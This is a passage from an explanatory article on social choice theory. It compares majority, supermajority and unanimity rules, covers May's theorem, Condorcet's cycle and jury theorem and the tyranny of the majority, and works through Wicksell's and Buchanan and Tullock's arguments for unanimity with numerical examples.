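# Majority rule, consensus and the tyranny of the majority in groups of many agents

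## Agents, preferences and decision rules

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' differing preferences into a single decision. It covers elections, parliaments, juries, committees and any other case where one outcome binds everyone, including those who wanted something else. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the subject in 18th-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Its central dispute, over which decision rule a group should use, is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the jurist Samuel von Pufendorf compared simple majority, a larger qualified majority and unanimity as early as 1672. All three rules still have defenders. Other writers think a good rule must take into account how strongly each member cares, or that some matters should not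 be decided by any vote.

### From many rankings to one choice

An agent is anything with preferences that a collective decision might count, such as a person, an animal or an AI system. The theory assumes only that each agent has a ranking of the options that is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). The mathematics does not require agents to be human, and researchers have applied the same results to the criteria that one person weighs in making a decision.

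A preference profile is the list of every agent's ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, so three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different profiles. A decision rule takes a profile and returns a collective choice, and applying such a rule is called aggregating preferences. Theorists picture a rule as a table that lists the group's choice for each possible profile. Two voting procedures with different instructions count as the same rule if their tables match.

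The table also makes it easy to count the possible rules. Three voters choosing between two options, with no abstentions, can produce eight profiles. A rule can assign each profile a win for either option or a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Many are absurd, such as the rule that the option with fewer votes wins. Theorists therefore state properties that a good rule should have and then look for rules that have them.

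Rankings don't show how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. An agent who faintly prefers x to y and an agent whose livelihood depends on x both rank x above y, so a rule that uses only rankings treats them the same. Utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is for an agent, do show strength of preference, but it is unclear whether anyone can measure them.

One of the options is usually the status quo, which stays in force if no proposal gathers enough support. Several of the best-known rules differ only in how hard they make it to replace the status quo.

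### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

Under simple majority rule with two options, the one that more agents prefer wins. If each vote for the first option counts as +1 and each vote for the second as −1, the first wins when the sum is positive, the second wins when it is negative, and a sum of zero is a tie. The natural extension to three or more options is to hold this contest between every pair. Under plurality voting, by contrast, the option with the most first places wins, even if most agents don't rank it first. J. Roland Pennock points out in the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule* that plurality elections are common but, strictly speaking, violate the majority principle.

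Under a supermajority rule, the status quo changes only if a share of agents well above half agrees, such as two thirds or three quarters. Under unanimity, it changes only if no agent objects. In a group of 100 where everybody votes and a tie leaves the status quo in place, a proposal needs 51 votes under simple majority, 67 under a two-thirds rule, 75 under a three-quarters rule and 100 under unanimity. The number of agents needed to block it falls from 50 to 34 to 26 to 1.

 

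High thresholds can also prevent a group from reaching a decision or long delay it. Papal elections use a two-thirds rule, and in 1740 the cardinals elected Benedict XIV only on the 225th ballot, as the book chapter *Majority Decision* recounts. John Paul II later allowed election by a simple majority after 33 failed ballots, but Benedict XVI reversed the change in 2007.

A consensus process differs from the unanimity rule, although people often use "consensus" and "unanimity" as synonyms. In a consensus process, agents discuss and revise a proposal until nobody is willing to block it, and their preferences may change as they do so. The unanimity rule only determines whether a given proposal passes under given preferences.

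*Majority Decision* summarises the work of the sociologist Philippe Urfalino, who found this pattern in many pre-modern and non-European assemblies. These assemblies had no separate voting stage and no formal right of veto. Members talked until nobody openly disagreed, or else postponed the matter or passed it to another body. The Polish parliament of the 17th and 18th centuries, by contrast, had a formal veto.

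The absence of open disagreement is weak evidence of agreement. Some of the assemblies Urfalino describes shut stubborn minorities out of the discussion or coerced them informally. Pennock cites medieval councils that prized unanimity and reached it by wearing dissenters down, shouting at them or threatening them.

### Three properties of a rule

The Pareto property requires that if every agent prefers one option to another, the group does too. It is the least controversial demand on a rule, but it is awkward when a unanimous preference rests on beliefs that cannot all be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting it, because each overestimates his chance of winning.

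Anonymity means that the result does not depend on which agent holds which preference. If two agents swap ballots, the result stays the same. A dictatorship is not anonymous, and neither is a shareholders' meeting in which some votes weigh more than others.

Neutrality means that the rule favours no option, including the status quo, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. Supermajority and unanimity rules are deliberately not neutral. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, 60 votes out of 100 are enough to block a change but not to pass one. Sometimes there is a good reason for this bias. Rabbinic criminal law requires a majority of two to convict but only a majority of one to acquit, according to a second encyclopedia article titled *Majority Rule*.

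Ties make it hard to satisfy all these conditions at once. Letting the chair break a tie violates anonymity, letting the status quo win violates neutrality, and drawing lots violates a stricter version of neutrality. European parliaments usually let the status quo win a tied vote on an ordinary motion, but draw lots when the tie concerns their presiding officer. *Majority Decision* sensibly concludes that violating one of these conditions may be harmless.

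### The Condorcet cycle

With two options, simple majority rule gives a clear answer apart from ties. A third option can destroy it. Condorcet's example needs only three agents:

| Agent | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer x to y, so x beats y by two votes to one. Agents 1 and 2 prefer y to z, so y beats z. A single agent with consistent preferences would then prefer x to z, but agents 2 and 3 prefer z to x, so z beats x. Every option loses to another, so whichever one the group adopts, two of the three agents would prefer a different one.

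Each agent has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences are inconsistent because a different pair of agents makes up each majority.

If all combinations of voters' preferences were equally likely, majority cycles would be probable in large electorates. Real preferences have more structure than that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which even small systematic departures from the equal-likelihood assumption make cycles much rarer. Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot then occur. Where preferences lack such a pattern, Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty well beyond majority voting.

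### The tyranny of the majority

A cycle leaves a majority without a settled choice, but an older worry concerns majorities with clear preferences. John Adams used the words "tyranny of the majority" in 1788, in an argument against government by a single elected assembly. Many writers, including Christopher Voparil in the encyclopedia article *Tyranny of the Majority*, credit the phrase to Alexis de Tocqueville, whose book came almost half a century later.

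The idea is older than Adams's use of the phrase. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison reported complaints that American governments decided too many measures by "the superior force of an interested and over-bearing majority". He called the danger faction, which he defined as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. A minority faction can cause trouble, but the majority can vote it down, which is not possible when the faction is itself the majority.

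Madison's remedy was to enlarge the republic without changing the voting threshold. A larger republic would contain more parties and interests, so a majority would be less likely to share a motive for oppression and would find it harder to act together if it did. The argument depends on the group's members actually having varied interests.

Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), asked why anyone who would refuse absolute power to one man should grant it to many, since people do not change their characters by gathering together. He thought a wronged American had nowhere to turn, because the majority chose the legislature, controlled the executive and filled the juries. He complained that there was no sure barrier against abuses, but did not say that they were frequent.

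The chapter's most telling evidence is a conversation in which a Pennsylvanian assured Tocqueville that free Black residents had an undisputed right to vote. He then explained that none had come to the polls because they were afraid of maltreatment, and the magistrates could not protect them against the prejudice of the majority. This is one informant's account, but it describes a kind of oppression that could not be found by reading the statutes.

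In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a self-governing people still needs protection from itself. Those who exercise power are not always those over whom they exercise it, and "the will of the people" means in practice the will of the largest or most active part. Central to his argument was the claim that society can oppress people without passing any law. Disapproval and custom may carry lighter penalties than a court, but they leave "fewer means of escape" and reach much further into the details of life. If Mill was right, changing the voting rule can solve only part of the problem, because a two-thirds requirement in parliament does not help someone whose neighbours have stopped speaking to them.

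### Losing a vote and suffering tyranny

Whenever agents disagree and one outcome must bind them all, some of them lose. This happens under unanimity as well as majority rule, since one objector in a group of 100 can preserve the status quo against the wishes of the other 99. Losing a vote is therefore not in itself oppression. Tyranny of the majority occurs when a majority uses its votes or social pressure to impose serious, lasting or rights-violating harm on a minority. This definition covers three different complaints.

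One complaint about majority rule is that the majority can impose a large loss for a small gain. Suppose a new road would raise the utility of 51 agents by one unit each and reduce the utility of the other 49 by ten units each. Under simple majority rule, the group builds the road, for a total gain of 51 and a total loss of 490. The complaint makes sense only if the units mean the same thing for different agents. Arrow denied that they do, holding that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". In daily life, however, most people readily judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a delayed train is for another.

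Another complaint about majority rule is that some minorities lose every vote. An agent with an even chance of losing each vote would lose ten independent votes in a row about once in a thousand tries, but a persistent minority, which faces the same majority on every question, loses all ten. Even if each loss is small, this minority lacks the hope of winning later that gives other losers a reason to accept the result. Tocqueville wrote that American parties accepted the majority's right to rule because they all hoped to use it themselves one day. Mill likewise thought that most minorities would shift but, as Voparil notes, made an exception for antipathies of race and religion. In 1994 the legal scholar Lani Guinier focused on that exception, arguing that winner-take-all voting can leave racial minorities permanently powerless in a divided society.

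The last complaint is that the majority has violated a right. A single decision against a single agent can do this, and it is still wrong even if the majority gains more than that agent loses. Which interests deserve such protection is a separate dispute.

The Pennsylvania case plausibly involved all three wrongs, which may be why one phrase came to cover them. But each can easily occur without the others, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the rest. A rule that weighs how strongly agents care would stop the road, but it would not help a group that loses a little on every vote while the majority gains slightly more.

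### An example with 100 agents

A single example makes the rules easier to compare. One hundred agents must choose among three proposals, x, y and z, and the status quo, s. They fall into three groups, and agents in the same group have the same preferences. The last four columns give the utility of each option to each agent in the group, from 0 for the worst option to 10 for the best. The example assumes that a unit of utility counts the same in every group.

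| Group | Number of agents | Ranking, best to worst | x | y | z | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | x, y, z, s | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 30 | y, z, s, x | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 15 | s, z, y, x | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

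## The case for majority rule

Under simple majority rule, x wins in the group of 100 because the 55 agents in group A prefer it to every other option. It beats y, z and s by 55 votes to 45. The other 45 agents all rank x last, but this doesn't affect the result. Anyone who defends majority rule has to explain why x should win despite their ranking.

The legal philosopher Waldron (2014) lists three usual defences of majority voting in *Five to Four*: it is efficient, it tends to find the best answer, and it respects political equality. Efficiency alone is a weak defence, because tossing a coin is quicker than counting votes. The other two are more serious. Mathematicians and economists have added arguments from the formal properties of the rule, the best known of which is a theorem from 1952.

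### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must be anonymous, be neutral, and give exactly one result for every profile, where a tie counts as a result. It must also be positively responsive: if x is winning or tied, and one agent moves towards x while the others don't change, x wins outright. Moving from y to indifference, or from indifference to x, counts as a move towards x.

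Hansen (2009) goes through the short proof step by step in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, slides with the same title as May's paper. The proof begins with anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who casts which vote. The result can therefore depend only on how many agents prefer x, how many prefer y and how many are indifferent.

Suppose equal numbers of agents prefer x and y, and the rule picks x. If every agent switches sides, the result must switch to y by neutrality. But the totals are the same as before, so by anonymity the result must still be x. The rule can't give both results, so equal counts must produce a tie.

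Positive responsiveness settles every other case. Suppose three agents prefer x and two prefer y. If one of the three became indifferent, the vote would be tied at two each. When that agent moves back to x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner, so a lead of one vote is enough. Each further move towards x widens the lead, and x still wins. Neutrality gives the matching result for y.

All four conditions are necessary, because dropping any one of them allows rules other than majority rule. Hansen gives an example for each. A rule that counts one agent's vote twice fails only anonymity. A rule under which x needs more than twice as many votes as y to win fails only neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless the vote is unanimous fails only positive responsiveness, since an option that gains a fourth vote out of five is still tied. A rule that adopts both options when the votes are equal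 fails only the requirement of a single result.

Positive responsiveness is the condition most open to question, because it requires both that extra support never hurts an option and that a single extra vote always breaks a tie. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, keeps only the first requirement. Many rules then qualify, and simple majority is the one with the fewest ties. But if an odd number of agents all vote and one option has to win, as in a five-member committee that must choose, simple majority is the only rule that treats the agents alike, treats the options alike and never counts extra votes against an option.

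May's theorem is proven, so a critic of majority rule has to reject one of its conditions. Defenders of supermajority and unanimity rules reject neutrality, usually openly. People who want particular groups to hold vetoes reject anonymity. A critic can also object that the rules May considers record which option each agent prefers but not how strongly.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's side

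May's conditions concern fairness. The political scientist Douglas Rae instead asked which rule would best serve a self-interested committee member who did not know what the committee would vote on. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's answer. Among all rules that pass a motion once it has a fixed number of votes, from one vote up to the whole committee, simple majority rule gives a typical member the lowest probability of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes, if members vote independently and future preferences are unknown.

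Suppose five agents each vote yes or no with equal probability. Under simple majority rule, an agent that votes yes gets its way if at least two of the other four also vote yes, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of their votes. The chance is the same for an agent that votes no, so the overall probability of getting its way is 11/16, or 0.6875. If change needs all five votes, an agent that votes no always gets its way, but an agent that votes yes does so only one time in 16. The overall probability is then the average of 1 and 1/16, or 0.53125.

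| Yes votes needed | Chance of getting its way when it votes yes | Chance of getting its way when it votes no | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.53125 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 0.3125 | 0.625 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 0.625 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.53125 |

In a group of five, an agent whose vote makes no difference still ends up on the winning side half the time, by luck. An agent can improve on that only through cases in which its own vote decides the outcome. Under majority rule, this happens when the other four split two against two, which occurs 6 times in 16. Under unanimity, it happens only when the other four all vote yes, which occurs once in 16.

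The calculation treats an unwanted change and a missed change as equally bad. A defender of high thresholds would most obviously deny this premise, and even a modest difference between the two can alter the result. In the five-agent case, if an unwanted change is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed one, the agent does better under a rule that requires four votes. If it is more than four times as bad, unanimity is best.

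A critic can also argue that agents know which side they will be on in future votes. Eddie Hyland's chapter *Majority Rule* describes a group of Reds and Blues in which each party always votes as a bloc against the other. If three of the five agents are Reds, and the Reds favour change half the time, the Reds win every vote under majority rule. Under unanimity no motion passes, so each agent gets its way half the time. An agent that did not know its colour would still prefer majority rule, since it would have a three-in-five chance of being a Red and winning every vote, but an agent that knew it was a Blue would prefer unanimity.

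Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compared rules by agents' expected utility and reached a similarly conditional conclusion. They considered anonymous rules under which no agent can ever gain by misreporting its preference. In many settings, majority rule gives agents the highest expected utility of any such rule. But in some settings where agents' preferences are correlated, another rule is better for all of them.

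Agents may also have unequal stakes. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that majority rule can still maximise total welfare in large elections if voting is voluntary and takes effort.

### Three or more options

May's theorem and the Rae-Taylor result both concern a choice between two options. May thought a group's choices from pairs would be enough to determine its choice from a larger set. Arrow objected, as Hansen recounts, that this is true only if the pairwise choices are transitive, and a Condorcet cycle shows that they may not be. With more than two options, plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, also satisfy May's conditions.

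The same limit applies to the Rae-Taylor result. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2024) found that when all votes have equal weight, an agent has the best chance of getting its top choice under plurality voting and gets the best average ranking of the outcome under the Borda count, neither of which is simple majority rule.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, defend majority rule for larger sets of options. They use five properties, and the first three are the Pareto property, anonymity and neutrality. The fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a winning option still wins if a losing option drops out. The fifth requires a single winner, except when the votes divide in certain rare exact proportions, such as an even split. No rule has all five properties for every possible profile, so they ask what happens when agents hold only some of the possible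 rankings. They call a set of rankings a domain, and a rule works well on a domain if it has all five properties whenever every agent's ranking comes from that set.

Simple majority rule always has the first four properties. It fails to pick a single winner only when there is an exact tie or a Condorcet cycle, so it works well on every domain whose rankings can't combine into a cycle.

The most familiar such domain is that of single-peaked preferences, as in the tax-rate example. The options lie along a line, and each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of the American presidential election of 2000. Of the four main candidates, Ralph Nader was furthest to the left and Pat Buchanan furthest to the right, while Al Gore and George W. Bush stood between them, with Gore on Nader's side. A Gore supporter might have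 ranked either Nader or Bush second, but was unlikely to rank Buchanan above Bush.

Single-peaked preferences can't produce a cycle, because in a Condorcet cycle each of the three options comes last in some agent's ranking, but no agent with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options on the line last.

Preferences in the 100-agent example are single-peaked, with the options in the order x, y, z, s. When preferences have this form, the middle agent's favourite beats every other option. Here the middle agents, the 50th and 51st from the x end, both belong to group A, so x wins even though it is at one end of the line.

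Other patterns in voters' rankings also rule out cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin cite the French presidential election of 2002, in which polls suggested that nearly everybody ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. They remark that such polarisation is good for majority rule, because a cycle needs each option to come in the middle of somebody's ranking.

Their theorem gives a sense in which simple majority rule works well on the most domains. If any voting rule works well on a domain, simple majority rule does too. And if another rule gives a different result from simple majority on some domain where simple majority works well, setting aside exceptional ties, then simple majority works well on some domain where the other rule does not.

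Plurality voting illustrates the second part. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates left, centre, right. Another 30% rank them centre, right, left, and 30% rank them right, centre, left. These preferences are single-peaked. Left wins a plurality election with 40% of the vote, but if centre withdraws, right wins with 60%. Plurality therefore violates independence. Under simple majority rule, centre beats left by 60 to 40 and right by 70 to 30, whether or not the third candidate stands.

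The Borda count needs still narrower domains. It works well only if, among any three options, there is one that all agents rank in the same place, whether first, second or third. That excludes four of the six possible rankings, whereas majority rule needs only two excluded, one from each of the two possible cycles.

*On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, proves that no rule that produces a transitive group ranking can work well where majority rule fails. Suppose the voters are divided into many equal groups, and an option beats another whenever only one group opposes it. Let group 1 rank the options x, y, z, let group 2 rank them y, z, x, and let all the others rank them z, x, y. Only group 1 prefers x to z, so z beats x. Only group 2 prefers y to x, so x beats y.

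By transitivity, z must then beat y, although groups 1 and 2 both prefer y, so an option can win against two opposing groups. Repeating the argument shows that an option can win against three groups, then four, and finally all but one. This contradicts the starting assumption that the side with all the groups but one wins. Similar arguments rule out a tie and a victory for the lone group.

A critic of this theorem will probably deny that a good rule must satisfy independence. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that independence is more controversial than the other properties, especially among supporters of the Borda count. They also grant that neutrality may be inappropriate for constitutional amendments, where a society might want to require overwhelming support for any change.

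Another limitation is that the theorem compares the domains on which rules work perfectly and does not measure how badly they fail elsewhere. A group that expects cycles might reasonably prefer a rule that always picks a winner, even if it occasionally violates independence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Sometimes a group votes on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a defendant committed a crime. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can then be much more reliable than any of its members. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half, and their judgements are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

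P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of n. With p = 0.6, three voters are right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Eleven voters reach about 0.75, and 101 voters reach about 0.98. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1.

Larger groups do better because two voters added to a group are more likely to correct an error than to introduce one. They can change the result only if the group was divided by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. In a vote that close, the other votes cancel out, so the majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single voter. The chance that the majority is wrong and both new voters are right is 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.144. The chance that it is right and both new voters are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.096. If p is below one half, new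 voters are more likely to introduce an error than to correct one, and a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

The theorem supports narrow majorities less than one might expect from its large numbers. If nine judges are each right with probability 0.6, and neither answer is more likely at the outset, four votes on each side of a 5–4 decision cancel out, and the decision is right with probability 0.6, the same as one judge's opinion. Waldron likewise concludes that arguments of this kind work poorly for the bare majorities common on the United States Supreme Court.

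Independence is the premise that most often fails. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their judgements statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and sources of error, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose the evidence is sound in eight cases out of ten, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the other two cases the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right 20% of the time. The average voter is right 60% of the time, as before. But a very large group gets nearly all the sound cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so accuracy levels off at about 80% as the group grows.

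Voters' judgements may be independent once their shared evidence is taken as given, but the theorem then requires voters to be right more often than wrong even when that evidence is misleading, which is hardly plausible. Dietrich (2008) concludes that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both premises, independence and competence, at once. The *Jury Theorems* entry describes a weaker result that avoids this objection, in which larger groups are more reliable without becoming infallible. This result still gives a group some reason to count many votes.

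The case for majority rule is also weaker when some people are more competent than others. A single expert who is right with probability 0.7 does better than a majority vote among three people who are each right with probability 0.6. The philosopher David Estlund answers that no one can identify the experts beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded from the decision could rightly object to being ruled by them.

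A simpler objection is that jury theorems require a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, and there may not be one. Some political questions do have one, because people who share an aim can disagree about how to achieve it. But the agents in the 100-agent example want different outcomes, so the fact that 55 of them prefer x is no evidence that the other 45 are mistaken.

### Political equality

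The argument from political equality applies whether or not there is a right answer. Hyland develops it from the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle of equal intrinsic worth, that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Ideally, every agent would get what it wanted. When that is impossible, satisfying 55 agents comes closer to the ideal than satisfying 45. Letting the 45 prevail would also make power unequal, because each member of the smaller group would have had more influence than each member of the larger one.

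A two-thirds rule also gives every agent one vote, so "one person, one vote" is not enough to justify majority rule. The majoritarian must add that a rule biased towards the status quo favours the people who like it. For a single decision this seems right, since 34 contented agents can defeat 66 who want a change. A defender of the two-thirds rule can reply that every agent has the same power to block, and that each will want to use it on some occasion. How good this reply is depends on whether the same agents benefit from the status quo every time.

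Waldron goes further than Dahl's argument requires. He suspects that majority decision is the only procedure consistent with equal respect, which he interprets narrowly to avoid richer ideas of respect that are themselves disputed. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, calls the inference a non sequitur. Any account of fair procedure will be controversial, but that does not make majority rule neutral between the accounts, because it is itself one of several competing interpretations of equal respect. *Majority Decision* makes the more modest and more defensible claim that May's theorem captures at least part of the democratic idea of political equality.

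The argument is weaker for permanent minorities. If preferences are independent and randomly distributed, each agent can expect to win more often than it loses over a long series of votes, but a permanent minority can't expect this because the same majority outvotes it every time. Hyland reports that some theorists regard such minorities, such as Catholic nationalists in Northern Ireland, as effectively disenfranchised.

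The philosopher Brian Barry disagreed, arguing that power is the potential to affect a result and that each Blue has as much of it as each Red. The Blues lose because fewer agents agree with them. His definition supports the claim that majority rule treats agents equally, but it gives the Blues little reason to be satisfied with that equality. The political scientist Anthony McGann makes the bolder claim that majority rule protects minorities better than any alternative.

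Majority rule is not the only procedure that gives agents equal power. A group could draw one ballot at random and follow it, which would give every agent the same chance of deciding. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the example of a lifeboat to show that chance is sometimes fairer than a vote. If one passenger must go overboard to save the rest, the passengers should draw lots, because a vote would be decided by friendships and grudges.

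Waldron, in *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, agrees that a majority vote is an unfair way to choose the victim, but thinks the example is a poor guide to politics because legislators mostly choose general principles. Passengers might disagree about whether to draw lots or to sacrifice whoever is least likely to survive, and Waldron sees nothing unfair in settling that disagreement by majority vote. This reply is persuasive as long as the passengers can't tell whom each principle would harm. If everyone can see that one passenger is gravely ill, they know that voting to sacrifice whoever is least likely to survive means choosing that passenger.

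## The case for unanimity and consensus

If sacrificing a passenger needed everyone's consent, the gravely ill passenger in the lifeboat could refuse. Under a unanimity rule, no decision can leave an agent worse off than the status quo, by its own judgement, unless it agrees. Majority rule doesn't guarantee this. The best-known case for unanimity, which economists first made about taxes, rests on this protection.

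### Wicksell's test for a public measure

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked when it is just to tax people. He thought that taxation, being coercive, is legitimate only under rules that free individuals could accept (Filoso, *The Impossible Unanimity*, 2026). He called it "a blatant injustice" to force people to pay for an activity that does not benefit them or even harms them (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

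His answer was to let people vote on a public measure together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to require everyone's approval. People who vote yes show that they expect the measure to be worth at least what it costs them. If everyone votes yes, nobody expects to lose. A majority vote shows only that more than half expect to gain, and they may gain less than the others lose.

Suppose three agents are considering a bridge that costs 90. It is worth 40 to each of the first two and nothing to the third. If each pays 30, the bridge passes under majority rule by two votes to one, because the first two gain 10 each while the third loses 30. Under unanimity it would fail however they split the cost, because the bridge is worth only 80 to them in total, so at least one agent would have to pay more than it is worth to them.

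Unanimity can also help pass a good measure that a majority would reject. Suppose a different bridge, also costing 90, is worth 80, 20 and 10 to the three agents. If each pays 30, only the first agent gains, so the bridge fails by two votes to one. If they pay 66, 16 and 8 instead, all three gain. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, reports that Wicksell thought many spending programmes were like this bridge.

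Unanimous approval is only evidence of what people expect, and their expectations can be wrong, as with the two duellists who both expected to win. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, Wicksell was willing to accept three quarters or seven eighths of the vote because complete agreement would take too much effort to reach. These lower thresholds give dissenters less protection than unanimity does. In a group of 100, a seven-eighths rule could make 12 agents pay for something they oppose.

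### Buchanan and Tullock's model

Buchanan and Tullock turned Wicksell's compromise into a general model. In the model, one agent chooses a decision rule for a group without knowing which side it will be on in later votes. The rule sets how many members must agree before the group acts. The agent expects two kinds of cost that depend on this number.

External costs are the losses that an agent bears because of other agents' decisions. They are highest when any single member can order the group to act. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where anyone can have a street repaired at public expense. Residents who order repairs enjoy most of the benefit and pay only a small part of the bill, so the town spends too much on streets. Fewer harmful decisions get through as more members must agree. Under unanimity the agent can block anything that would harm it, so its external costs fall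 to zero.

Decision costs are the time and effort that agreement takes. As the number of members who must agree increases, these costs rise slowly at first, because if one member demands too much for its support, the others can turn to someone else. Near unanimity they have hardly anyone else to turn to, so members can gain by holding out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of bargains the group fails to make. They think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

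The agent adds the two costs and picks the number of required agreements with the lowest sum. Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without measuring anything, so the figures here are invented. In a group of 100, let n be the number of agents who must agree. Let the external cost be 100 − n and the decision cost be 400/(101 − n), which climbs steeply as the group runs out of agents who could replace one who refuses.

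| Agents who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 103 |
| 51 | 49 | 8 | 57 |
| 67 | 33 | 11.8 | 44.8 |
| 81 | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| 91 | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

With these figures, the best rule requires 81 of the 100 agents to agree. That number would rise to 91 if agreement cost a quarter as much, and to all 100 if it cost nothing. It would fall to 51, a simple majority, if agreement cost 6.25 times as much.

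The model therefore supports unanimity as a benchmark, not as a rule for everyday use. In the book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational agent would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort. They hold that any lower threshold needs a justification, and they accept the time and effort of reaching agreement as that justification.

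The right voting threshold depends on the subject. Decisions that alter property or other individual rights can impose very large losses, so an agent will want near-unanimity for them. Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where an exception to a zoning rule may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. For services such as policing or mosquito control, doing nothing also causes large losses, so the agent will accept a lower threshold.

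A requirement of more than half the votes is the lowest that prevents two opposing groups from repeatedly reversing each other's decisions. If 49 votes out of 100 were enough, 49 agents could pass a motion, the other 51 could repeal it, and the 49 could pass it again. Buchanan and Tullock therefore go too far when they see nothing special about one half and remark that 51 per cent doesn't seem much better than 49.

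Rae's committee member, who also had to choose a rule without knowing the future, did best under simple majority. The two results differ mainly because Rae left out bargaining. In his calculation, one objector defeats a motion that the other four members want. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, the four can amend the motion or pay the objector, so a worthwhile proposal fails only when the bargaining takes too much time and effort.

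### Paying for consent

In the 100-agent example, unanimity leaves s in force, because the 15 agents in group C prefer it to everything else. This looks like a bad result, since the other 85 agents all prefer y to s. Moving from s to y would raise utility by 8 for each agent in group A and by 5 for each agent in group B, a total gain of 590. Each agent in group C would lose 6, a total loss of 90.

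If agents can transfer utility, for instance by paying money that is worth the same to everyone, the gainers can buy group C's consent. Suppose each agent in A and B gives up 1.5 units. That raises 127.5, or 8.5 for each agent in C. Compared with s, every agent is now better off:

| Group | Utility under s | Utility under y | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | −1.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | −1.5 | 8.5 |
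| C | 10 | 4 | +8.5 | 12.5 |

Any total payment from 90 to 590 could leave nobody worse off than under s. The agents share an interest in reaching a deal but have opposed interests in its terms, and they would bargain over the 500 units between those limits.

Buchanan and Tullock treat the willingness to compensate as a test of whether a change is worth making. Suppose smoke from a factory harms nearby residents. If the harm is greater than the cost of preventing it, some combination of taxes on the residents and subsidies to the factory should win everyone's consent. If no such combination exists, even if bargaining took no time or effort, they conclude that the supposed cost of the smoke is not real. That conclusion is hard to accept, because what people will pay depends on what they have, and the smoke still harms a family too poor to pay the factory to stop polluting.

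A later chapter, *The Structure of the Models*, concludes that any voting rule can lead to the same decision if voters can freely compensate one another. If 51 people would gain $100 each from a law and 49 would lose $100 each, the gainers can use $4,900 of their $5,100 gain to compensate the losers, so the law can pass even under unanimity.

The same reasoning applies to the group of 100. Without payments, x wins under majority rule. But B and C would together gain 360 if the group chose y, and A would lose only 110, so B and C could pay A to accept y. The group can reach y under either rule, but C receives the payment under unanimity and A receives it under majority rule. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal to the agents even when it doesn't affect the decision.

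Most societies forbid people to sell their votes. Buchanan and Tullock expect agents to trade votes across issues instead. In this practice, called logrolling, an agent gives way on a question it cares little about in return for support on one it cares about more. Logrolling is a cruder way to compensate agents than money, and it requires a series of decisions on which their priorities differ.

### A theorem about unanimity

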